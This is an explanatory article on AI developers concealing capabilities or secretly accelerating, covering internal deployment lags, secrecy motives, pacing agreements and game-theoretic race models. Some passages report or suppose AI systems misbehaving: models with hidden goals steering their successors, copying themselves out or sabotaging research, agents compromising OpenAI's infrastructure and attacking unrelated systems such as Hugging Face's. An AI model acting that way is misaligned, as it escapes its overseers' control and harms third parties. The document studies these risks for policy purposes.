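# Concealed capability and secret acceleration in AI labs

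## What it means for an AI developer to hide progress

Frontier AI developers, the companies and state projects that train the most capable AI models, know more about their newest systems than outsiders do. They build, test and use a model before the public can try it, and they never have to sell it. A developer can therefore be further ahead than it appears, because it may have a stronger model than any on the market or may be improving its models faster than its rivals and government believe. Researchers study when a developer would want to hide such a lead, how well it would judge the risks of hiding it, and what could reveal it. Their subject is what people hide from other people, and a separate line of research covers whether an AI model can hide its own abilities from its makers.

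### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science for policymakers, divides AI development into six stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model learns general patterns from that data. Post-training then adapts it to particular uses, for instance by rewarding good answers, and developers alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Engineers combine the finished model with other software, deploy the resulting system, and then monitor and update it. Deployment can be internal, to the developer's own staff, or external, to customers.

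Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's abilities and safety tests, gives dates for the model's move from internal use to limited release. During training, Anthropic saved successive versions of the model and kept a "helpful only" variant without safeguards. Early signs of unusual ability worried the company enough that it held a 24-hour internal safety review, its first of the kind, before opening the model to widespread staff use on 24 February 2026. Outside groups, including some government bodies, also tested the model. On 7 April, six weeks after widespread staff use began, Anthropic published the card and offered the model to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity, but not to the general public.

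Outsiders normally learn about an AI product only once it is on sale, when customers report what it does, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors study it. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that use inside the company produces none of these signals, so information gets out only when the company decides to share it. Regulators therefore need some information before they can request more. Under one proposed US law, for example, officials could demand a developer's code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but they would already have to know which company to ask.

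Outside testers see models earlier, but only briefly. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, records that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had three weeks with OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. SecureBio, another assessor, had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

Internal deployment means a developer's use of its own model inside the organisation, whether or not it ever releases that model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, limits the term to systems that only the developer can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) objects that this leaves out models that customers can also use but that do sensitive work inside the developer, such as generating training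 data or evaluating other models. The wider definition suits the question of hidden progress better, because a developer can use a model it sells to the public for internal work it hasn't announced.

A developer's internal capability is what its best unreleased model can do. Its deployment lag is the time between having a capability internally and outsiders being able to see it. The lag can end before a model is generally available. For Mythos Preview, it ended with the system card, although most people still could not use the model. Stix and colleagues found only a few recorded lags. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and took more than a year to release its Voice Engine system. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT was released.

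### Silence, concealment and boasting

Non-disclosure is the neutral term for not telling outsiders about a capability or a pace of work, whatever the reason. A delay in telling them is not by itself a sign of bad faith. A developer that finishes training a model in March and tests it until June without mentioning it has not disclosed it during that time, but few people would object. Even METR, which wants far more openness, accepts in its January 2025 post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that responsible disclosure does not require announcing every capability immediately. It compares this to a researcher who finds a software flaw and delays disclosing it. It also acknowledges that keeping a model's existence secret gives some protection against theft.

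Concealment, more narrowly, means deliberately keeping a capability or a pace of work from people who would act differently if they knew. Suppose that in May officials ask the same developer whether it has a model that can break into well-defended networks, because they would restrict the use of such a model. The developer has one, but its managers describe only the model the company sells. Everything they say may be true. This differs from ordinary non-disclosure in its purpose, which outsiders can rarely observe. Motives are also often mixed, since a company may hold a model back for safety testing and also be glad that its rivals do not know about it.

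Secret acceleration means working faster than rivals, governments or the public believe, especially by using AI to do AI research. A developer that used to need a year for each new generation of models might cut that to six months but still release only one a year. Its customers would notice no change, and after a few years its internal model would be several generations ahead of the one it sells.

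Overclaiming is the opposite of hiding progress, since the developer announces more than it has. Outsiders can easily mistake inflated advances for real ones because they learn of both through the company's own statements. A developer can also overclaim without lying. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which scores on standard tests often overstate how useful a system is in practice because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real work. A company that presents a record score on a coding test as proof that its model can replace an engineer has overclaimed, even if the score is correct. The same company may exaggerate its products to investors and keep quiet to regulators about its research tools, so evidence of overclaiming does not rule out concealment, or the reverse.

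### Hidden from whom

Concealment depends on how people would react, so hiding progress always means hiding it from someone, and different groups could do different things with the knowledge.

Rivals who learn that a developer has advanced could copy the work or speed up their own, a response called pursuit. Charnock and colleagues note that details about a developer's models and computing power can alert competitors to a new training run well before release, and that news of a large shift of computing power towards internal research could push competitors to speed up their own. Governments could inspect, restrict or requisition the work. Investors could raise or lower the price at which they will fund the company. The public could prepare for the advance or object to it. METR gives the example of image generators, where people who know that a model can fake photographs of anything can distrust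 photographs accordingly and are harder to fool.

A developer can also hide progress from people inside the company. If the board and safety team don't know a model exists, the board cannot oversee it and the safety team cannot test it. Stix and colleagues describe internal models that are open to the whole company, to selected teams, or to a few leaders. They divide the last group into models open to the chief executive, senior executives and board, models the board cannot use, and models open only to the chief executive. They present these as possibilities and report no company that limits access to the chief executive alone. Still, the list is useful because people often speak of what "the company" knows when only some people in it may know.

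A developer can also be open with one audience and closed to another. Charnock and colleagues base their proposals on this distinction, with short summaries for the public and fuller reports for regulators and trusted assessors. The choice of audience matters for pacing, which means holding development to a speed that safety work can match. A developer can do this alone in private, but developers that agree to do it together need some way to see how fast the others are moving.

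### Why a model need not be sold to matter

AI research automation can make it worthwhile for a developer to keep its best system unreleased, which would waste money with most products. AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce their successors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into four activities: choosing research ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI can take over anything from a small part of one activity to all four.

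*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, were doing 3.1 workdays of work in the company's research organisation for every workday by humans. Before June, the agents had done less than the humans. OpenAI also reports that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but failed three quarters of the harder tasks in writing the code that runs finished models. People still set the priorities, and OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures. Outsiders have the figures because OpenAI chose to publish them, and the company argues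 that the law should require such tracking.

A company can use a model that does research to build a better next model, without selling access to customers. Stix and colleagues argue that a company able to go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions might see income from selling access as small by comparison. Selling access would also give competitors the same tool. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of release because what a company does with its best model today determines which products exist later, and when.

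Stix and colleagues give an example of how fast a gap could open. They start from an estimate that algorithms become three times more efficient each year, so after a year a developer needs a third of the computation to train a model of the same ability. If efficiency begins at E₀, then after t years it is E₀ × 3ᵗ. Now suppose an internal AI system raises the yearly gain from threefold to ninefold, so that efficiency follows E₀ × 9ᵗ. Setting 9ᵗ = 3 gives t = ½, so the developer makes a year of ordinary progress in six months. They call this a tripling of the rate, which is right for the yearly multiplier, but progress is twice as fast in calendar time.

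When progress speeds up, a lag of the same length can hide more of it. A six-month lag covers an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times at the old pace and three times at the new pace. If the gains come from software alone, the developer also does not need to build new data centres that outsiders might notice.

This is a thought experiment, and its weak point is the assumption that AI help raises the pace of progress and keeps it high. Chan and colleagues think some speed-up is plausible, but say that shortages of computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into real work might keep it modest. They also complain that outsiders have little data to settle the question.

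### Why risk begins before release

In a January 2025 post, METR argued that powerful AI, unlike most products, can cause harm before it is released. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, and this danger lasts as long as the weights exist, even if nobody runs them. Employees can misuse a model in secret. A model that pursues goals its developers did not intend could also sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's computers during training or internal use. A test just before release comes too late for all of these risks. METR still considers such tests necessary, but asks developers to test earlier as well, at the latest before widespread internal use. It also asks for better security, monitoring of internal use and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

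Three months later, Stix and colleagues extended the argument. They reason that internal models may run with weaker safeguards than products do, because safeguards often reduce ability and the users are trusted staff. Internal models may also have access that no customer's model would get, such as permission to change the company's code or use its computing clusters. From this they develop two scenarios. In one, a model with hidden goals does more and more of the research and shapes its own successors. In the other, a few people use a rapid internal advance to gather economic or political power before anyone outside notices.

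These works were arguments when they appeared, and Stix and colleagues acknowledged that they had little information on what companies did internally. Events have since supported part of the case. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's pre-release tests missed and that emerged during limited internal use. In July 2026 OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. By September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* held that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that teaches models by reward. That is close to METR's position but stricter in one respect, since it applies before staff begin using the model. Practice has been slower to change.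 The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, a comparison of developers by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use rather than after. Apollo's second scenario, the quiet gathering of power, remains conjecture.

During the deployment lag, a developer is often the only judge of whether its precautions are good enough. If it rates its judgement, safety or chance of success higher than the evidence warrants, others will find it hard to correct that overconfidence.

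### The selection problem

The known cases of hidden progress are the ones somebody revealed, so they may not represent the ones that stayed hidden. This selection problem affects the lags collected by Stix and colleagues. Outsiders know about GPT-4's six-month lag because OpenAI mentioned it, and about Anthropic's early model because an employee spoke to a journalist. A developer has little reason to hide a lag once the product is out, and may enjoy mentioning how far ahead it was. But a model that a company used for two years and then quietly retired would not appear in such a list.

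The known cases probably overrepresent secrets that were kept briefly, were shared by many people, or led to a product. Nobody can say how large this bias is. A lack of known cases is weak evidence that nothing is hidden, but it is not evidence that hidden programmes exist.

One remedy is for outsiders to examine a developer's internal models and progress before anything leaks. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used them and how fast they were progressing. An embedded assessor, an outside evaluator with continuing, employee-like access to a developer, could follow changes that a single exercise would miss. Both approaches require the developer's consent, and a company with something to hide may decline.

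The other evidence has different gaps. Formal models can show when a developer would benefit from hiding progress, while experiments and past changes in secrecy law show how people and firms behave when they can hide information. Researchers can study old government and corporate secrets from beginning to end, but they can't yet do this for today's AI companies. Outsiders must instead piece together legal disclosures, insiders' accounts and physical traces such as electricity use.

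## What a developer gains and loses by hiding progress

Whether a developer gains by hiding an advance depends on who would otherwise learn of it. Rivals and officials might act against the company's interests, while investors, customers and job applicants tend to reward companies that seem to be ahead.

Much of the reasoning about motives comes from a speculative 2025 forum essay. Its author asks whether an AI company could hide an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems improve AI so fast that they overtake people in every important field. The author thinks such secrecy is somewhat unlikely but plausible enough to worry about. The essay is informal and has little data, and several commenters disputed its premises.

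### Rivals

Hiding progress keeps ideas from competitors. A rival that learns which training method worked can skip the experiments that failed. Rivals can also learn from a model through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations", as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his weblog. A developer can prevent distillation by not selling access to the model, even if it announces that the model exists.

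News of an advance can also make rivals hurry. The forum essay predicts that the winner of the AI race will take most of the rewards, so a company in the middle of an intelligence explosion would want its competitors to relax, and an announcement would make them redouble their efforts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, similarly thinks that Anthropic induces other companies to race on both ability and safety practice by trying to lead the industry in both. Amodei accepts part of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that a leading company has more influence over how others behave but also accelerates the field.

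A developer far ahead could gain by revealing its lead, because rivals that see no chance of catching up might spend their money elsewhere. A competitor only six months behind has good reason to speed up instead. Even distant rivals would give up only if coming second were worth little. One commenter on the forum essay doubted that it is, because cheap models already do much of the work of expensive ones. If the commenter is right, rivals are less likely to give up, but the leader also has less to protect.

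### Governments, thieves and the public

The forum essay suggests that companies might hide progress from their own government for fear it would slow them down, shut them down or nationalise them. That fear became better founded in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Relations seemed easier by the end of September, when technology executives met President Trump at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A developer has little to fear from telling officials about an advance under those terms, but the forced withdrawal in June is a reason to doubt that they will last.

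A government might also want the work kept secret. The first country to build AI far beyond human ability would gain a large strategic advantage, and states usually run important military projects in secret. In that case, the company would tell some officials and hide the work from everyone else. According to the forum essay, even some important decision-makers in government would probably not know what was going on.

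Protection against theft is a more respectable motive, and one that even METR accepts. An AI system that can do AI research is unusually valuable to steal, because a hostile state could use it to catch up. But intelligence agencies have good reason to watch the leading developers whatever they announce, and the essay lists the agencies' likely success as an objection to a secret project. If they succeeded, a foreign government would know about a model that the developer's own legislature might not know about.

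Public alarm matters to a company mainly because it can lead to regulation. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026), by the blogger josefely, cites an Associated Press-NORC poll from early October 2026 in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slow. Most of the public would therefore not welcome a company's announcement of a sudden acceleration. Yet OpenAI published its figures on automated research, so fear of public alarm has not stopped every developer from disclosing progress.

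### Investors, customers and recruits

The forum essay's author offers three guesses about why AI companies advertise their progress despite the attractions of hiding it: some founders enjoy building in public, a famous product makes hiring easier, and investors care about revenue and user growth, which a secret product cannot have. Anthropic's preparations for its November 2026 stock-market listing fit the third guess. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, says the company boasted beforehand of a potential $30 trillion market.

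Customers also compare the models available today, so a developer that holds back its best model may lose them to a competitor whose model is worse than the hidden one. Some of those customers will not return.

A company that forbids publication has a harder time recruiting the researchers it most wants. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explains that publishing lets researchers show their skill to colleagues and future employers. He thinks this matters most to the best young researchers, who have the most to gain from it.

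Ten years later, in his November 2026 essay, Amodei described a related effect from the employer's side. He writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. In any case, these recruits come for a visible practice rather than a visible capability, so a company could attract them by publishing an admirable safety policy while saying nothing about its best model.

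### When the best model is worth more inside the company

Several of these reasons for showing progress would weaken if AI did most of the research. The company would need fewer recruits, so it would lose less by putting off people who want to publish. It might also earn more by using its best model than by selling it.

Computing power is scarce, and a chip that serves customers is not available for research. Suppose an hour on a group of chips brings in $100 from customers. If human researchers can produce only $60 worth of progress in that hour, the company should sell it. If AI agents can produce $150 worth, the company gives up $50 with each hour it sells. These numbers are invented, and in practice nobody can value research so exactly. The company would be betting that a better model later, and any income or power it brought, would make up for the lost sales.

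The need for capital would weaken less, because automated research still requires a great deal of computing power. But a company can demonstrate its model privately to a few large investors, so needing money doesn't necessarily give it a reason to show the public. The effect of prestige is harder to predict. The forum essay suggests that founders who now like publicity might change their minds once secrecy offered a faster route to something much bigger.

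A developer can hold a model back without hiding it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. A developer that lost interest in customers would have a reason not to release its best model, but it would need another reason to conceal it, such as fear of rivals or officials. Concealment would, however, cost it no sales if it had nothing to sell. If the model accelerates research, rivals, thieves and officials have more reason to act, so the developer has more reason to hide it.

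The main critic in the comments doubted that events would go this way and expected steady acceleration without a sudden jump. The critic pointed out that greater intelligence often brings diminishing returns, argued that competition would reduce the value of being slightly ahead, and thought the evidence so far favoured openness. The essay's author replied that progress could be smooth inside a company and still look abrupt from outside. If a developer keeps to its usual release schedule while its internal work speeds up, each new product will be a bigger step than the last. This answers the objection about sudden jumps but not the objection that competition would make a secret lead less profitable, however quickly the company achieved it.

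### Could a company keep the secret?

A motive for secrecy matters little if secrecy is impossible. The forum essay's author considers several practical obstacles and finds none of them decisive.

Hiding a major acceleration risks leaks, because hundreds of people at an AI company would normally know about it and any of them could talk. The essay suggests that AI systems might do most of the work, so that far fewer people would need to know. If each of n people independently has a 1% chance of revealing a secret in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is over 99% for 500 people and about 18% for 20. Real colleagues influence one another, so the exact figures mean little, but the risk clearly falls when fewer people know. Shifting the work to AI systems would also take time. One reviewer of the essay objected that companies are slow to reorganise and would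 respect their employees' wishes, which the author considered a reasonable but minor objection.

A leak also has to convince people. The author fears that the public would dismiss an employee's announcement of an intelligence explosion as more AI hype, and would more readily believe a report that a model had caused real harm. A commenter replied that records of the model's research, or enough internal correspondence about it, could be persuasive. That reply made another commenter somewhat more hopeful about whistleblowers.

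*Fundraising.* The essay's author estimates that an intelligence explosion could cost anything from $70 million to $2 trillion, and takes $10 billion to $100 billion as the main case. Private investors have paid for projects of that size before. The Channel Tunnel cost about $21 billion in today's money and the Gorgon gas project in Australia $54 billion. OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025, and the Associated Press has since reported that Anthropic's stock-market listing brought in about $81 billion. But these examples don't show that investors would pay as much for something hidden, because the Channel Tunnel's backers knew what they were buying and Anthropic's had seen its products. The author argues more convincingly that a company could keep selling weaker models and use the income to support the stronger one.

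Large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and the electricity they use. But a company could build most of them before the acceleration began, and those that serve customers look much like those that run AIs doing research. Outsiders can therefore see how much computing power a developer has more easily than how it uses that power. In principle they could work out that a company had far more chips than its public products required, but they would need good estimates of how many people use each product and how much computation each use takes, and they usually have neither. If the acceleration lasts only a few months, it may also be over before anyone finishes the calculation.

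*The need for users.* To improve a model, a developer may have to watch many customers use it. The essay's author raises this objection but doesn't answer it separately. One possible reply is that internal use also produces feedback, but a company that relied on it would learn mostly about AI research and much less about medicine or law. The objection is therefore strong for a general-purpose product and weaker for a research tool.

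Leaks and the need to raise money seem to be the most serious obstacles to secrecy at present, because frontier developers still employ many people and spend enormous sums. These obstacles would matter more for a secret that had to last years than for one that had to last a few months. A developer should also find it easier to hide the pace of its work than the work itself, since it can admit to having an internal model and stay vague about how much the model helps.

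### Bostrom's case for and against openness

A developer's interests may conflict with everyone else's. Bostrom asks whether openness in AI development is good for the world as a whole. He generally uses "openness" to mean publishing code, algorithms and scientific findings as promptly as possible. He also considers openness about data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately, because a developer can be open about one and closed about another.

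He expects openness to do mostly good in the short term. When developers publish existing techniques, more people can use them at little extra cost. In 2016 he thought this benefit was small because companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu already published so much.

Over a period long enough for new research, openness has an uncertain effect on the speed of progress. A company may invest less in research if it cannot keep the profits from its ideas, but researchers who share results waste less effort repeating each other's work. Companies also have some reasons to innovate even if everything is public, because copying takes time, which gives the originator a head start, and doing research helps a company understand other people's research. Bostrom distinguishes a rule that makes all developers more open from a decision by one developer to be more open than is profitable. The second is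 more likely to speed up progress, since it does not reduce the rewards that other companies expect. However, he cites an economic model in which even this kind of openness crowds out so much commercial research that growth falls.

Bostrom's long-term worry is that openness about code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten the competition between leading developers around the time advanced AI arrives. A developer with a one-year lead could spend six months on safety work and still finish first. If its rivals had read its papers and were only one month behind, it would lose the lead by spending those six months. In his terms, winning the race could become incompatible with using any safety method that causes delay or limits performance.

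He does not conclude that secrecy is better. The answer may depend on whether the aim is to benefit people alive today, who would miss benefits that came too late, or to count all future generations equally, in which case a delay for safety does relatively little harm. Openness about safety measures and goals seems good to him under either aim.

This argument gives a responsible developer a public-spirited reason to keep some of its work private, but a less responsible developer can use it as an excuse. A lead helps safety only if the leader uses the extra time for safety work. The danger Bostrom describes comes from giving rivals information they can use, so it is a much weaker reason to withhold information from a regulator or assessor who will keep it confidential.

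### How an agreement to slow down changes the reward

By the summer of 2026, many people inside the companies wanted a way to slow the race. The statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) was published in July with the signatures of more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories warn that automated research could accelerate AI beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Their one request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They do not ask for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools are for slowing development if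 that ever becomes necessary.

In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must now slow the rate at which they make models more capable, though without stopping training altogether. His reasons are that AI's growing ability to build its successors has drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it for safety work.

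His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company takes in embedded assessors, who check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and Amodei wants governments to require it of the others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult.
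- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei calls the first step the key to verifying any pacing commitment. Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) shows why verification matters with an example in which a company devotes 66% of its computing power to making models more capable when nobody is pacing, and 20% under a pacing agreement. If two such companies of equal size have no agreement, both use 66% and neither is ahead. If both sign and one secretly stays at 66%, it devotes 3.3 times as much computing power to this research as its honest rival. It could not have gained that advantage without the agreement, because the rival would also have been working at full speed. If AI does the research, the advantage can also grow, since each improved model helps to build the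 next.

A slowdown agreement also removes much of the reward for openness. A company that announces a surprising advance today can expect praise and investment, but under an agreement the same announcement might reveal a violation. Because every participant knows the others have this reason to hide progress, even a company that would prefer to comply may cheat because it expects the others to. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each do better by betraying the other, although both would gain from cooperating.

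Dean and Larsen expect companies to try hard to evade any disclosure system during a slowdown, and they propose extra auditing that they think could hold the error to about 6%. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison between embedded assessors and the supervisors who work inside banks. He argues that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can punish a bank severely, whereas a voluntary assessor has no such power behind it. He also points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. In his November essay, Amodei partly answers the first objection by proposing legislation that would include embedded assessors and a limit on how fast AI systems improve their successors.

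A longer slowdown would give a cheat more time to build up an advantage. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. The possible cheats would then include governments, which can finance a secret project without customers or private investors. No agreement to slow down exists yet, even among American companies. *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, published by The Information, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took his staff through three industry proposals in October 2026, and predicts that the developers will find it hard to agree on any common plan.

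## Formal models of hidden progress

Developers are unlikely to keep an agreement to slow down if each thinks the others could break it unnoticed. Economists and philosophers have studied this problem with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. They have also studied whether a race becomes safer or more dangerous when competitors know how far along the others are. They have reached opposite conclusions using different models, but each model's assumptions are stated exactly, so readers can identify which assumption accounts for the disagreement.

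Modellers usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Why knowing more can make a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model that several later ones build on. Several teams race to create the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

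A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 after a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. With e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and with e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. µ measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. The larger µ is, the more the teams tend to differ in capability, and the less often cutting corners changes the winner.

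Armstrong and colleagues find the equilibrium for three states of knowledge. For two teams, their formulas give the results below, where x is a team's own capability and Δ is the gap in capability between the two teams. A safety level cannot exceed 1, so any higher figure means full precautions.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level | Disaster risk if e = 1, µ = 2 | Disaster risk if e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
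|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | µ/(2e) | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | x/(1 + e) | 33% | 78% |
| Both teams' capabilities | Δ/e | 42% | 67% |

With e = 1 and µ = 2, a team that knows neither team's capability takes full precautions, because it already expects to win half the time and cutting corners would put those wins at risk too. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, because it would probably not win anyway and so has less to lose. When both teams know both capabilities, the danger comes from close races. The leader can take precautions only up to the point where the follower would find it worthwhile to overtake by dropping its own, so a narrow lead allows few precautions.

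These results give mathematical form to the worry Bostrom later described in his 2016 paper on openness, but they don't make a general case for secrecy. A developer can't choose to be ignorant of its own capability, so its choice is between the last two rows of the table. Hiding is safer in the example with strong enmity and a larger µ, but revealing is safer in the other. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy can interfere with the trust teams would need to reach an agreement. Teams don't decide what to reveal, because the model fixes what each team knows before the race starts.

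### When luck makes openness safer

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace that certainty with a chance of winning that depends on a number they call decisiveness, m. Their competitors are two states. If their scores are k₁ and k₂, the state with score k₁ wins with probability

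e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

Suppose one state's score is 0.1 higher than the other's. With m = 0, it wins half the time, because its lead makes no difference. With m = 6, it wins about 65% of the time, and with m = 50, more than 99%.

Under this rule, a race in which everyone knows everyone's capability is less risky than one in which each state knows only its own, unless decisiveness is high. In the 2023 manuscript of the article, Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this reverses at m = 6 for the values they plot. When capabilities are revealed, states that find they are far apart compete less, and states that find they are close cut corners to get ahead. When luck plays a large part, cutting corners only slightly improves a state's chance of winning, so even close rivals keep most of their precautions.

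The manuscript illustrates the two effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the belief by saying his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States built missiles rapidly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 to the Soviets' four. Accurate information might have prevented some of that buildup. But in October 1957 the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, revealed a close race, and President Eisenhower sped up an American satellite programme that he had given low priority, which succeeded four months later. Both cases show rivals speeding up, but they give little evidence of how many precautions each side dropped, which the model also predicts.

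Decisiveness is hard to measure. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works, and high when a new technology is a version of an existing one. Frontier AI partly fits both descriptions, since each model builds on the last but nobody knows which new method will work. If developers become better at predicting what an investment will yield, openness between close rivals could become more dangerous.

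Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser's tests are dangerous too, the overall risk rises because each state's precautions protect it from only part of the danger, which gives it less reason to take them. In a forum summary of the work, Emery-Xu and colleagues warn readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including their own.

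### Pacing when internal models are hidden

Unlike these two models, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes a promise to hold back and a way for one competitor to respond when another breaks it. The paper came out in September 2026, the month Amodei called for pacing. Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-seeking firms would keep to a safe pace without a government forcing them.

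Each developer chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold represents the level of capability that safety research and public institutions can cope with. It rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the developers do. A disaster can happen only when the leader is above the threshold. It can then happen at any moment, at a rate λ called the hazard, and it permanently ends both developers' profits. Pacing here means staying exactly on the threshold by advancing at speed g.

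Until a disaster happens, a developer with capability A₁ whose rival has capability A₂ earns profit at the rate e^(αA₁ − βA₂). Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both earn more when they advance together. Developers also discount future profits at rate r because they would rather have the money now.

Progress can stay hidden because of the deployment lag, L. A new model earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only after its developer has had it internally for a time L. Each developer paces as long as everything it has seen is consistent with its rival pacing. If it ever sees anything else, it races at full speed from then on. The arrangement survives only if neither developer would do better by secretly racing.

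Pacing for ever is worth

P(0) = 1/(r − g(α − β)),

measured in multiples of the developer's current rate of profit. Profits grow at the rate g(α − β) because both developers advance at speed g, and they lose present value at the rate r.

Secretly racing is worth

B(L) = ∫(0 to L) e^(−(r − α + βg)s − Λ(s)) ds + e^(β(1 − g)L) × ∫(L to ∞) e^(−(r − α + β)s − Λ(s)) ds.

Here s is the time since the cheat's faster work first reached the market, and Λ(s) is the total hazard accumulated by then. The rival notices at once and begins to race, but its own faster work takes a further L to reach the market. The integral from 0 to L adds up the cheat's profits during this period, when it sells models from a full-speed programme and the rival still sells models from a paced one. Afterwards both sell the results of full-speed work, but the cheat keeps a lead of (1 − g)L, which multiplies its profits by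 e^(β(1 − g)L) until a disaster ends them.

A longer lag gives the cheat a bigger lead before anyone can respond, so B(L) rises with L while P(0) stays the same. Hidden progress therefore makes pacing harder to sustain. How much harder depends on the hazard, and Fudenberg and Koh's Proposition 4 separates three cases, which are simplest to state for a hazard that is constant above the threshold:

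- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing fails at every lag. That quantity is the extra growth in profit that each developer enjoys when both race instead of pacing, so racing pays even if everyone does it.
- If the hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β) but below (1 − g)α, pacing can hold only while the lag is no longer than the value at which B(L) equals P(0).
- If the hazard is at least (1 − g)α, pacing can hold at any lag. That is the extra growth in profit for a developer that races alone, so even a perfectly hidden race would not be worth the danger.

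When the hazard grows as developers move further above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold worth the same amount. They also prove that both developers racing is an equilibrium at every lag, so although a short lag can make pacing possible, the developers might still race because each expects the other to.

### A worked example of the lag

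Suppose α = 0.4, β = 0.2, g = 0.5 and r = 0.3, with time in years and a constant hazard of λ = 0.15 above the threshold. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real company. The dividing lines between the cases are 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The hazard lies between them, so the lag matters.

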